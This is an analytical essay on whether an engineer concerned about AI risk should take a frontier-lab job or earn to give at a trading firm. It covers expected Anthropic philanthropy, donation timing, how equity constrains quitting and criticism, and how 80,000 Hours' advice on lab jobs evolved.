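In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours helped survey leaders of effective altruist organisations about how much money would make up for losing a recent hire for three years. The answers for senior staff averaged millions of dollars. These surveys are poor evidence about hiring in 2026. The sums were hypothetical, a few very high answers can pull up an average, and the organisations had already chosen these people, who were presumably better than the next applicant.

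The more recent evidence suggests money is becoming easier to find. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety and global health, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July because it expected considerably more funding for such work. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it might grow a lot and spend faster. But Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, warned in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that spending charitable money well is hard. Finding good projects and hiring people to run them doesn't get easier just because a donor becomes richer.

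None of this shows whether a particular organisation is short of money or people. A small nonprofit with three strong candidates and money to hire one is short of money, even if other organisations are not. The engineer could ask several nonprofits whether they would rather have $325,000 a year or a person with the engineer's skills, and what they would do with each. If a nonprofit can name two people it would hire next month, that is stronger evidence that it needs the money than a general statement that it could always use more.

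### Money from the labs

Most of the expected new money comes from Anthropic's shares. The table combines KSL's figure for the founders' pledge with TechCrunch estimates reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The founders' figure uses the listing price of $83, and the fund's figure uses about $95.

| Source | Approximate value | Who decides where it goes | Progress by November 2026 |
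|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | $112 billion, from 80% of their shares | Each founder | Pledged |
| Employees | $23 billion | Each employee | Pledged |
| Company match | $53 billion | Follows the employees' gifts | Over 550 million shares reserved |
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion, from 5% of the company's shares | Anthropic | First $200 million committed to studying AI's effect on workers |

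These sums are far larger than anything charities have received so far. The limits on selling keep many employees from giving away most of their shares until next spring. The amount they finally give will depend on the share price and on whether they keep their promises. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. Some shares will go into donor-advised funds, which let people donate now and recommend grants later, so money that counts as given may not reach a working charity for years.

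TechCrunch's estimates imply that the company would add about $2.30 for every dollar employees pledged. If every pledge falls under one of the two sets of terms, roughly two-thirds of the pledged value comes from people hired before mid-May 2024. New hires are therefore unlikely to be able to give nearly as much.

Even a small part of this money could make an outside donor's dollar do less good. Suppose the safety field spends $300 million a year, and a tenth of the employees' pledges and matching shares reaches it evenly over ten years. Its spending would rise to about $1.06 billion a year. If the good done by one more dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, that dollar would do 28% as much good as before. The trading job's 218 minutes would shrink to about 62, while the lab's safety job would still add about 181. This comparison overstates the lab job's lead if the new money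 attracts many more researchers, since one more researcher would then matter less too.

### What outside donors can fund

Some work may not benefit much from lab money. Anthropic has said that its fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political giving, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns. Unlike a US foundation, it doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns, though Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, said that decisions therefore stay with the company.

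Employees choose their own causes, and TechCrunch's interviews suggest that many will support AI safety research. But the matching scheme is for charitable gifts, and US law limits how much charities can lobby and forbids them to support candidates. An engineer at a trading firm could fund a campaign for stricter AI laws, including laws that Anthropic opposes, without giving up a match. Political gifts usually aren't tax-deductible, so they cost the donor more, and the law caps donations to federal candidates.

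An outside donor could also support groups that investigate or criticise the labs. Anthropic employees could do the same, and some probably will, but a watchdog that gets most of its money from one company's staff has a reason to be gentle with that company, even if no donor ever complains. Wolfolds told The New Indian Express that nonprofits tend to reshape their programmes to suit the available money.

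Large funders with no connection to a lab aren't easy to find. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit personally, but the nonprofit still has more to give when Anthropic does well.

Smaller donors also keep charities from relying on one funder. The effective altruism movement learned this when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its main funders, went to prison for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, expects midsize donors to have an outsize role despite the new fortunes. At the assumed cost, the trading engineer's $325,000 a year would pay for little more than one researcher, but one researcher could be a third of a new watchdog's staff.

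### When to give

A donor who expects AGI has to decide whether to give at once or invest the money and give more later. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled this choice in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). In their model, unspent money earns interest, while spending builds up research and influence, which both lose value over time. The chance that AGI goes well depends on how much research and influence there is when it arrives. Donors who spend everything at once give up the interest and get less from each extra dollar, but those who wait too long may still be holding their money when AGI arrives.

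Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that safety funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated the actual rate at no more than 3%. Their result depends on guesses about when AGI will arrive and how quickly extra spending loses value. They also wrote before Anthropic's shares were worth much.

The example engineer can simplify the calculation by using Lawsen's method for delayed careers. If safety donations are useless after AGI and the chance of early AGI is 30%, waiting four years to give is better only if the money grows by more than 43%, or about 9.3% a year. If the chance is 60%, the money would have to grow by about 26% a year. At an assumed return of 7%, giving now is better in both cases.

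The expected lab money adds to the case for giving early. If a dollar will soon do only 28% as much good, a dollar given beforehand does as much good as about $3.50 given afterwards. Part of that advantage may already be gone, because funders such as Coefficient Giving have begun to spend more in anticipation.

The best reason to delay giving is that AI may become able to do safety research itself. A donor could then fund research by paying for computing power, without having to find and train people. If a dollar bought ten times as much useful work in the last year before AGI, keeping some money for that year would make sense even with a 30% chance of missing it. But the donor would have to recognise that year when it came and compete with the labs for chips.

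The two jobs also make money available at different times. If AGI arrived at the end of the second year, the trading engineer could already have given $650,000 from salary. The lab engineer, with half the grant vested and a constant share price, could have sent at most $300,000 through the matching scheme while keeping the same amount, and limits on selling or giving away shares might have delayed even that.

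## How pay and shares affect the freedom to judge and to leave

People who argue for taking a lab job often assume that the engineer can quit if the work turns out to be harmful. Unvested shares make quitting harder, because the engineer gives up more money by leaving as the share price rises. Owning shares may also change what the engineer believes about the company, or what they are willing to say about it.

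### What it costs to leave

After one year at the lab, the example engineer has 9,000 shares still to vest. They are worth $0.9 million at the hiring price, or $2.7 million if the price has tripled. The engineer would have to work three more years to get them, so the cost of leaving is the difference between the lab's pay and the next job's pay over those years. The table assumes that the share price does not change after the first year and that a safety nonprofit pays $200,000 a year.

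| Share price after one year | Leaving for the trading firm | Leaving for a safety nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Gains $1.2 million | Loses $0.75 million |
| $100 | Gains $0.75 million | Loses $1.2 million |
| $300 | Loses $1.05 million | Loses $3.0 million |

The tripled price also makes the 3,000 vested shares worth $900,000, so an engineer who can sell them can more easily afford a pay cut. By the end of the third year, the engineer would own $2.7 million of shares and would forfeit only $0.9 million by leaving. The pressure to stay therefore eases with time, unless the lab keeps granting new shares, as many technology companies do.

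80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) warns of "golden handcuffs", which keep some people in jobs they think they should have left.

A waiting period before the first shares vest makes it especially expensive to leave just before it ends. With a six-month wait, the example engineer would get 1,500 shares on a single day. Someone who quit after four months would give up the $150,000 in shares and $50,000 in salary they would have earned by working two more months. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI told its staff in December 2025 that it would end its six-month wait. If shares vest monthly from the start, a new hire who dislikes what they find can leave after four months with a third of a year's shares.

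### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees normally keep their vested shares when they leave. In May 2024, Vox's Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been threatening to take back all the vested shares of departing staff who refused to sign an exit agreement, or who signed it and broke its terms. According to her description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agreement banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed.

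Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, refused. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, although he didn't yet know what he would want to say. The equity he stood to lose was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had at most about $350,000 besides. Refusing didn't free him completely, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

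After a public outcry, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he still had his. Altman also said he hadn't known about the threat to claw back equity. But Business Insider reported that Vox had published company papers from April 2023, which Altman had signed, setting up the holding company for OpenAI's equity. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

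Kokotajlo expected to lose the money when he refused to sign, so he was making a real sacrifice even though it ended well. A commenter on *OpenAI fallout* was shocked that nobody before him had refused. If nobody had, either the threat worked on almost everyone or few of those who left wanted to criticise OpenAI, and the people who signed weren't free to say which.

Others on LessWrong asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. If a safety researcher costs $250,000 a year, as assumed earlier, $2 million would pay for eight years of research. One commenter thought refusing was clearly better, because nobody who has promised not to criticise a major lab should lead work on AI safety. Kokotajlo has since published forecasts and scenarios about where the labs are heading, which would have been hard under a lifelong ban on criticism.

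Before accepting a lab's offer, an engineer should ask to see the exit documents and ask whether the company can cancel vested shares or bar former staff from share sales.

### Leaving before the shares vest

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic four months after joining and two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an interview reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Being able to say this was useful because people often dismiss warnings from lab staff as marketing.

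Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. At Stanford in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether keeping them undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that the stake was "blood money" but said that he liked money, and that he would donate it if he thought this would change anything, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. People on social media mocked him. A few days later he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He hasn't disclosed their value.

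Coxon had accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so his warning went against his financial interest in OpenAI. His audience still treated the shares as a reason to doubt him. He also told Reich that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, since he might have done more good by staying to do safety research.

Ivan Vendrov quit a junior job at Anthropic in 2023 after about eight months, also before any shares vested. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* quotes a friend who was impressed that he hadn't waited. Vendrov says he was so preoccupied with his doubts about the work that he never thought about the equity. Equity was probably easier to overlook in 2023, when Anthropic might have failed, than it would be at a company worth over a trillion dollars.

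### Whether a stake changes what people believe

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock and colleagues, tested whether people read evidence in their own favour. Pairs of participants played an injured motorcyclist and the driver he was suing for $100,000. Both read the same testimony and guessed what a real judge had awarded, earning a bonus if their guess was accurate. They then bargained over a settlement for real money.

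Among pairs who learned their sides before reading the testimony, the motorcyclists guessed $18,555 more than the drivers on average, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their sides afterward, the gap was $6,936 and 6% failed to settle. Participants who knew their side while reading seem to have given more weight to whatever helped it, even though this cost them money.

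Disclosing a conflict of interest may not fix it. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers look closely at a jar of coins and help someone else estimate its value. Advisers suggested $16.48 on average if they earned more when the other person was accurate, and $20.16 if they earned more when that person guessed too high. When advisers in the second group also had to disclose their incentive, the average rose to $24.16, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

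These experiments involved small sums and took about an hour. A lab engineer has far more money at stake, but also months to think and colleagues who will argue back. The bias probably exists at labs too, but its size there is unknown. It could well be larger, because the danger of a new AI model is much harder to check than the value of a jar of coins. Babcock's result also doesn't isolate the effect of money, since people given a side may start to identify with it, so an employee with no shares could be biased in the same way.

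### Whether shareholders speak out less

Nobody seems to have compared the shares lab employees own with what they say in public. Individual cases can't settle whether owning shares keeps employees quiet, because people who stay silent to protect their shares don't appear in the news.

Some staff speak out without leaving. The day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His holdings aren't public, but if he has the large stake typical of senior staff, it didn't stop him from saying something that could alarm investors.

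The employee petition on pacing AI development is the largest test so far. If Jasmine Wang's estimate is right, at least 90% of frontier lab staff didn't sign. Some of them will have disagreed with it, never seen it, or feared for their jobs, so the number is weak evidence about the effect of shares. Staff may also have thought that signing wouldn't cost them much money. A slowdown that applies to every lab should hurt any one lab's shares less than a pause by that lab alone, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay.

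A more informative study would compare the signing rate of people who joined a lab shortly before a large rise in its share price with that of people who joined it for similar work shortly after. The two groups would have similar experience but very different amounts of money at stake.

### Whether safety staff should refuse shares

Joe Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic started an argument over whether people like him should accept equity. One commenter thought that someone who evaluates an AI model's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by finding the model unsafe. An Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that he hadn't noticed his shares affecting him when he argued internally for commercially costly decisions. He thought his friends, his status and his fear of saying something wrong biased him far more. Another commenter pointed out that people often don't notice what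 influences them, as Babcock's experiment also suggests.

The commenters also disagreed about whether a warning is more persuasive from someone who owns shares or from someone who doesn't. A warning seems more credible when it could cost the speaker money. One commenter thought this works inside a company, where a shareholder can tell colleagues that they would all lose together. Outsiders find it hard to tell what is in a lab's interest, and many believe that talk of extinction is good for business, so it is better to own no shares when trying to persuade them. Coxon's experience at Stanford fits this.

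Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider if his role changed. He wanted the money partly to donate and partly for his family, his security and the freedom to fund his own projects later. He also noted that refusing shares would not remove other conflicts of interest, since an employee may also keep quiet to protect a salary.

The example engineer would give up half of the lab's pay by refusing the grant. If only safety staff were expected to refuse grants, some strong researchers would choose capability work instead, which was one of Carlsmith's worries. A lab could avoid that by paying safety staff the same total in cash. This seems the best solution for people who decide whether a model is safe to release, but an individual candidate may not be able to get it.

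Shares in other AI companies create a similar but weaker conflict. Carlsmith already owned some, and he points out that a lab employee has much more influence over their own company's choices than over other companies'. If a safety decision cut the lab's share price by 20%, an engineer with $1.2 million in lab shares would lose $240,000. If the same decision cut the price of a broad fund of AI companies by 1%, an engineer with $1.2 million in the fund would lose $12,000.

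### Safeguards

Savings outside the company and modest fixed costs make quitting easier. Lower costs also reduce the reserve an engineer needs and leave more pay to build it. Suppose the example engineer keeps $190,000 of the lab salary after tax and wants two years of spending in reserve. At $120,000 of spending a year, saving the required $240,000 would take almost three and a half years. At $80,000 a year, saving the required $160,000 would take about a year and a half, so an engineer troubled by the work could leave about two years sooner.

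Selling vested shares as soon as the rules allow adds to those savings and makes the engineer's wealth depend less on the share price, but it does not affect unvested shares.

As another precaution, the engineer can write down before joining what would make them leave. Babcock's participants were less biased when they read the evidence before learning which side they were on, and someone who hasn't yet received a grant is in a similar position. The conditions should be specific enough to be hard to reinterpret, such as "I will leave if the company moves me to capability work and won't move me back within three months". Vague ones like "if safety stops being a priority" will probably never seem to have been met. The engineer can also give a copy to a friend, who can ask whether any of the conditions have been met.

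That friend should work somewhere else. 80,000 Hours advises lab employees to keep talking to people whose incomes don't depend on the company's success. It suggests that researchers spend some working time with an outside safety group.

It also helps to settle the right to speak in advance. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need its approval for writing about his work there, but could otherwise publish freely if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. A less well-known engineer may get less generous terms, but has more bargaining power before signing than afterwards.

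Outsiders could reduce the financial cost of speaking up. *AI and integrity* proposes that donors cover 50% of whistleblowers' losses, because sums of $500,000 or more motivate people. Covering half of Kokotajlo's stake would have taken about $1 million. Donors would also need a way to tell whistleblowers from people who were leaving anyway. A commenter in simeon_c's discussion preferred to fund legal action against OpenAI, since a court victory would have freed other former employees too.

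### The same pressures at the trading firm

The trading engineer is paid in cash and keeps it after quitting. But leaving for the $200,000 nonprofit job would mean giving up $650,000 a year, or $1.95 million over three years. That is more than the lab engineer would lose if the shares were still at their hiring price, but less than if the shares had tripled. Some trading firms also defer part of each bonus. Someone used to spending most of $850,000 a year may find it impossible to live on a nonprofit salary, whatever they believe about AI.

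High pay at the trading firm gives the engineer little reason to think well of any particular lab, so they can criticise all of them freely. If they have bought AI shares as insurance against losing their job to AI, they have some interest in the industry's success but almost no influence over its decisions. They are more likely to deceive themselves about their own plans than about the labs, because high pay gives them a motive to believe that AGI is further off than it is, that donations do as much good as safety work, or that next year would be a better time to switch. An engineer who plans to stay for four years and then move to safety work should set a leaving date before the first bonus arrives and tell someone who will remember it.

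## What the AI safety community's career advisers recommend

An engineer who looks online for advice about the two offers will probably find 80,000 Hours first. Its recommendations have changed several times since it started in 2011, so its advice on this choice would have depended on the year.

### How the advice changed

In its first years, 80,000 Hours promoted earning to give and might well have advised the example engineer to join the trading firm. It moved towards direct work as charities reported that they lacked talent more than money. In 2015 it retracted its early advice on replaceability. It has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, according to its *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus*. Many of the jobs that address those risks are at frontier labs.

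80,000 Hours' June 2023 review of jobs at leading AI labs was fairly favourable to the labs. It said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed reasonably inclined towards safety. It considered advancing capabilities probably harmful overall, but guessed that many capability jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. For someone early in their career, it expected the skills and contacts to matter more than the work itself. When a reader asked which lab an engineer should pick, 80,000 Hours replied that it had no confident view, except that it thought these three took the danger more seriously than other labs.

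In May 2024 it decided to revise the review because events of the past year had made it more concerned about people working for these companies. OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty, and he had returned after employees threatened to leave. Senior safety staff had then resigned, reportedly because the company hadn't given their team the computing power it had promised. The table compares the 2023 review with the August 2024 revision.

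| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "It's complicated" | "It's complicated" |
| Most capability jobs | Probably harmful overall, but many junior ones may be fine | Steer clear unless you trust the company's leadership |
| View of OpenAI | Reasonably inclined towards safety | Has safety teams, but recent events raise serious concerns |
| Advantage listed in only one version | A chance to shape the lab's approach to safety | High pay and prestige |
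| Drawback listed in only one version | Jobs are very hard to get | Money and social pressure may cloud judgement |

The advice to an engineer considering a junior capabilities job therefore changed from something close to approval in 2023 to a warning a year later, although the overall verdict stayed the same.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI, which it thought companies might plausibly build by 2030. Five years earlier, most of its staff would have expected a much later date. It stopped planning new articles on unrelated problems and became more selective about listing jobs that don't deal with AI. A commenter objected that effective altruism was losing a trusted guide to other careers, and wanted the AI work to have its own site. 80,000 Hours replied that its existing site didn't reflect how urgent it thought AI was. It called the change a bet that might fail. An engineer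 who expects AGI in 2050 can still use its advice on particular jobs, but has less reason to share its sense of urgency.

Todd's book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, came out in May 2026. In an interview with Qureshi, he set out three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argued that not everyone should plan for the earliest date, since a new graduate may need years to gain the influence a senior official already has. He also wanted readers to stop thinking of AI safety as a job only for technical researchers, because many organisations told 80,000 Hours in surveys that they most needed operations staff, such as managers and accountants.

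Todd still recommends donating, but his example is better evidence of a shortage of people than of money. He said METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter, so finishing them all would take about four to seven and a half years. The trading engineer's donations could shorten that time only if METR found suitable people to hire, and the example engineer might be one of them.

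### The current advice on lab jobs

The current review is the August 2024 version with some later edits. 80,000 Hours wrote it for people who want to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, so it is little help to an engineer comparing the offers only for their own benefit. 80,000 Hours thinks a lab job is the best thing some readers could do, but that other jobs at the same companies might be extremely harmful.

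80,000 Hours finds one rule of thumb "pretty reasonable" as long as nobody knows how to build transformative AI safely: "don't do work where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI". It makes exceptions for work that reduces more risk than it adds, and for work that would help an unusually responsible company gain ground on careless ones. It also thinks that training larger models speeds up this progress more than adapting finished models for particular uses.

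It favours four kinds of work at the labs:

- technical safety research and engineering
- some governance research and advocacy
- writing and running the company's policies for releasing models safely
- information security, such as preventing the theft of models.

80,000 Hours warns against most other roles unless the applicant feels "awesome" about the company as a force for good. These include research and engineering to make models more powerful, product, marketing, sales, fundraising, communications, HR and operations. There are exceptions, such as an operations job that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company. The warning would probably apply to an engineer who keeps the training clusters running, but not to one who protects them from thieves. 80,000 Hours guesses that security work does good even at an irresponsible company.

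It thinks lab jobs suit people who

- understand the risks from AI very well
- question the effects of their own work
- can follow strict security practices
- are ready to leave, both financially and psychologically
- have good social skills, if the job depends on persuading others
- are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure.

Few people can judge the last of these in themselves. A commenter on the 2024 revision expected readers to assume that the warnings applied to somebody else, and suggested telling them that the job would be wrong for 95% of those who could get it. The commenter meant the figure only as an illustration, but the worry is reasonable, because an engineer who badly wants the job has a motive to judge themselves favorably.

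The current 80,000 Hours review discusses pay but gives no figures. It counts pay as an advantage, and notes that an employee could donate much of it, but also as a reason some people stay too long. Owning shares in a lab may worry later employers that need to be independent, such as governments and outside evaluators. Government institutes struggle to recruit because they can't match lab pay. 80,000 Hours also treats high salaries as evidence that the labs are short of talent, and infers that turning down a harmful job would slow the harm. The 2023 version gave more concrete advice on savings, which was to build up 6 to 12 months' worth.

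Someone reading the review today should check its facts against newer sources. These passages still describe 2024:

- It names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders "as of summer 2024".
- It describes Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI safety, as Meta's chief AI scientist, though he has since left the company.
- It credits AI companies with helping to bring about a US executive order on safe AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.
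- It praises Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy as an example to rivals, although the company has since dropped that policy's pledge to pause.
- It expects powerful AI "potentially in the next few decades", while the 2025 strategy rests on AGI being plausible by 2030.

The last of these matters most because, if AGI might arrive by 2030, an engineer has less time to put skills learned in a doubtful job to good use. The case for taking such a job as training is therefore weaker than the review implies.

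### What the experts said

Three surveys inform the review. 80,000 Hours published the answers to the earliest in full, as *Anonymous advice*, but gives no breakdown of the later two. For the earliest, it asked 22 people whether someone worried about AI should take jobs that advance capabilities, and 11 replied. It had picked the people it thought best informed, and knew that they held a range of views.

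Their answers fall roughly into three groups: five were open to capability jobs under certain conditions, four were opposed or sceptical by default, and two thought the answer depended mostly on the kind of work. There were few replies, all from a hand-picked group, so we can't infer from them what experts in general believe. Anonymity may have made people franker, but it also means readers can't tell which of them worked for a lab.

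The most hostile respondents thought that humanity was on course to build AGI before it could control it. One compared the companies to firms pulling in an asteroid for profit, and advised people to work only where they wouldn't push the frontier or publish anything that helped others do so. Another argued that some safety problems take years of work that has to be done in sequence. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, but humanity would survive only five years after AGI arrives. Then researchers have to start well before AGI arrives, and speeding up its arrival leaves them less time.

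On the other side, one respondent thought effective altruists worried too much about speeding up AI, because a single engineer's effect is small and easily outweighed by the knowledge and influence the engineer gains. Another would accept capability work at a large lab if the employee made labs trust each other more, for example by taking a percentage point off one lab's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it, though a tenth of a point might be too little. Such a change seems hard for any employee to measure, and this respondent advised people who couldn't judge it to stay out of capability research.

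Several of the people open to these jobs also warned about them. One said lab staff tend to come to believe that controlling AI will be fairly easy, partly because the belief suits them and partly because their colleagues share it. Another would support taking a capabilities job to learn only if the person kept friends who worried about AI and kept reading about the risks.

### One more author among 6,000

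The respondent listed as Expert 8 estimated that one more person would add only a six-thousandth to the field, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. The expert argued that the benefits of having a safety-minded person in the field should be much larger, because that person could learn from other areas, shape a lab's norms, and perhaps lead a new branch of safety research.

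A six-thousandth comes to 88 minutes of progress a year, or about 13 minutes under the labour assumptions that gave 3.7 minutes for an ordinary lab worker. That is small but not negligible, so the argument has to rest on the benefits to safety.

Those benefits depend on what else the person could do. Suppose an engineer could join a safety nonprofit now and stay for eight years, adding 42 minutes of safety progress a year, 336 in total. If they instead spent the first two years on capability work at a lab, and this made them 20% more productive in the other six, they would add 302 minutes and lose about 7 by speeding up AI, leaving 295. Going straight to the nonprofit is therefore better. But suppose the nonprofit wouldn't hire them without two years' experience, and their other option was an unrelated job that taught them nothing useful. Taking that job first would leave six years of safety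 work at normal productivity, or 252 minutes, so the capability job looks better. Expert 8's argument is therefore most useful to people who can't yet get a safety job.

80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical behaviour, and recommends trying hard to gain the experience elsewhere. But it also thinks an absolute rule against doing some harm as part of a plan to do more good is too dogmatic.

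### Other advisers

Before the 2024 revision, Zvi Mowshowitz said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the organization's guidelines on this were very wrong. In remarks that a commenter quoted under the revised article, he thought it acceptable to take a safety job at a lab after checking that the work really is safety work, but not to build more powerful models at OpenAI or DeepMind for career capital or influence. He said that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people were doing that dangerous work, so it was easy to find another way to learn about AI. He and 80,000 Hours would now give the same advice about most jobs, but they differ over capability work at a company the engineer trusts.

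Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, argued in the same discussion that people should ask how much a project advances capabilities relative to safety. He struggled to think of any useful safety work that didn't advance capabilities at all. An honest model, for example, is both safer and more useful to customers. His test suits how research is done better than a ban on anything that helps capabilities, but it is easier to abuse, since nobody can measure the ratio and the person estimating it often wants the project to go ahead.

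Another commenter suggested that people who take lab jobs should give away at least the difference between their pay and what a safety job elsewhere would pay, so that they can't mistake wanting the money for believing in the work. The example engineer would earn $600,000 a year at the lab, $400,000 more than the assumed nonprofit salary. Only $100,000 of that difference is cash, so they would have to give mostly shares.

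### The argument over the job board

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, which has listed vacancies at frontier labs. Critics say it sends idealistic people to companies that endanger everyone. Raemon's reasons in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024) included the company's broken promise of computing power, its secret exit agreements and the number of safety researchers who had already left. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good there, but thought they would need unusual skill and a clear plan, which a public job board can't select for.

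Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that listing a job doesn't endorse the employer. Since the news about OpenAI that spring, the board had listed only OpenAI's information security and direct safety jobs, a small share of the company's vacancies. He argued that even a reckless company shouldn't have its models stolen, and that talented people could do important safety work there without much political power. He said he would reconsider listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research for about a year or changed its stated goal to be less about safety.

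Raemon thought these tests relied too much on what a company said about its jobs. A company could call ordinary product work "alignment", and once it had broken a clear promise, its job descriptions were weak evidence. Barnes said he already left out jobs whose safety focus he doubted, but he didn't expect the team descriptions to be straightforward lies.

A commenter called Elizabeth argued that OpenAI is so famous that anyone able to do good safety work there would already know about it. In that case, the listing would mainly influence people who were hesitating, by making the job look approved. Barnes's reply doesn't address this objection. This replaceability argument about the advert has some force, but a good candidate may know the company well and still miss a particular vacancy.

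Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, proposed separate sections for employers that 80,000 Hours endorses and for jobs that might do good despite the employer. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wanted harsher labels. He compared safety work at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company to make its products less harmful. Barnes rewrote the job board's disclaimers within two days of the post. Raemon called the new wording an improvement but still insufficient.

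Barnes makes a good case that some of these jobs are worth doing, but his case for advertising them is weaker, because many people who browse a job board never read the longer article behind the disclaimer. Other boards have similar listings. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* has advertised an OpenAI job forecasting catastrophic risks, which it labelled as having a direct high impact on an important cause. The advertised salary was $325,000 a year, slightly more than the example lab's.

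### Advice for people already at a lab

80,000 Hours now also addresses people who already have these jobs. In *What should you do next?*, which accompanies a video about OpenAI, it tells frontier company staff that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon" and offers them personal advice. It doesn't explain there why the influence would disappear, but a likely reason is that companies will need their staff less as AI takes over more of the work.

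80,000 Hours gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led governance work there, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left and co-wrote *AI 2027*. Two of the three examples involve influence after leaving, so together they support working at a lab temporarily at least as much as staying there. 80,000 Hours also selected these examples because they were successes, and the number of people who tried is unknown.

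The example engineer would start with little influence and might not gain much before AI reduced its value. 80,000 Hours advises against taking a lab job mainly to change the company's culture. It suggests that employees spend nearly all their working time doing the job well, since managers listen more to strong performers.

Speaking up can also be unpleasant. One commenter on the 2024 revision had reported a bullying manager at News Corporation when he was 23, and called it the hardest thing he had ever done. Another had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute at a software company. Afterwards he faced intimidating meetings and was told there was no budget to promote him. Neither worked at an AI lab, where a sought-after researcher may have more protection, but a junior engineer who plans to raise ethical objections at work can expect something similar.

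### Ties between advisers, funders and labs

The people who give this advice are not independent of the labs. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder, now works at Anthropic, and his wife, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei, owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours also recommends Joe Carlsmith's essay about his move from Coefficient Giving to Anthropic.

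These ties could make advisers gentler on Anthropic than on its rivals. The review criticises OpenAI at length and Anthropic very little. But OpenAI's record in 2023 and 2024 gave advisers good reason to criticise it, and 80,000 Hours also cites an outside scorecard, AI Lab Watch, that ranked Anthropic first, so the uneven criticism is weak evidence of bias. In 80,000 Hours' favour, it became more cautious about lab jobs in general while these ties existed, and its reading list includes Mowshowitz as well as lab staff.

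Selection probably influences the advice as much as money does. 80,000 Hours warns that lab employees tend to believe in their company's decisions, because people who don't are less likely to work there. Advisers are self-selected too, since someone who thinks all lab work is wrong is unlikely to spend years helping people get lab jobs. 80,000 Hours also chose whom to survey.

80,000 Hours wants lab employees to keep friends outside the labs, but those friends may be less independent than they seem, since many people who worry about AI now have other friends at the labs or hope for grants from Anthropic's new millionaires. The example engineer could ask for a second opinion from someone who opposes all lab jobs, and a third from someone with no connection to AI safety.

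Nobody seems to have measured how many engineers have joined or avoided labs because of this advice, or whether they did more good as a result. Records of where people work after training programmes such as MATS, and what they earn there, can help a candidate judge their prospects. But the programmes choose strong applicants, many of whom might have got the same jobs without the training.

80,000 Hours could easily test part of the question. Cotton-Barratt said he would be surprised if a survey found that fewer than 10% of the job board's visitors took a listing as a kind of endorsement, and 80,000 Hours could run that survey. It could also show its warning about lab jobs to a random half of visitors, count how many in each half click through to apply, and ask them a year later where they work.
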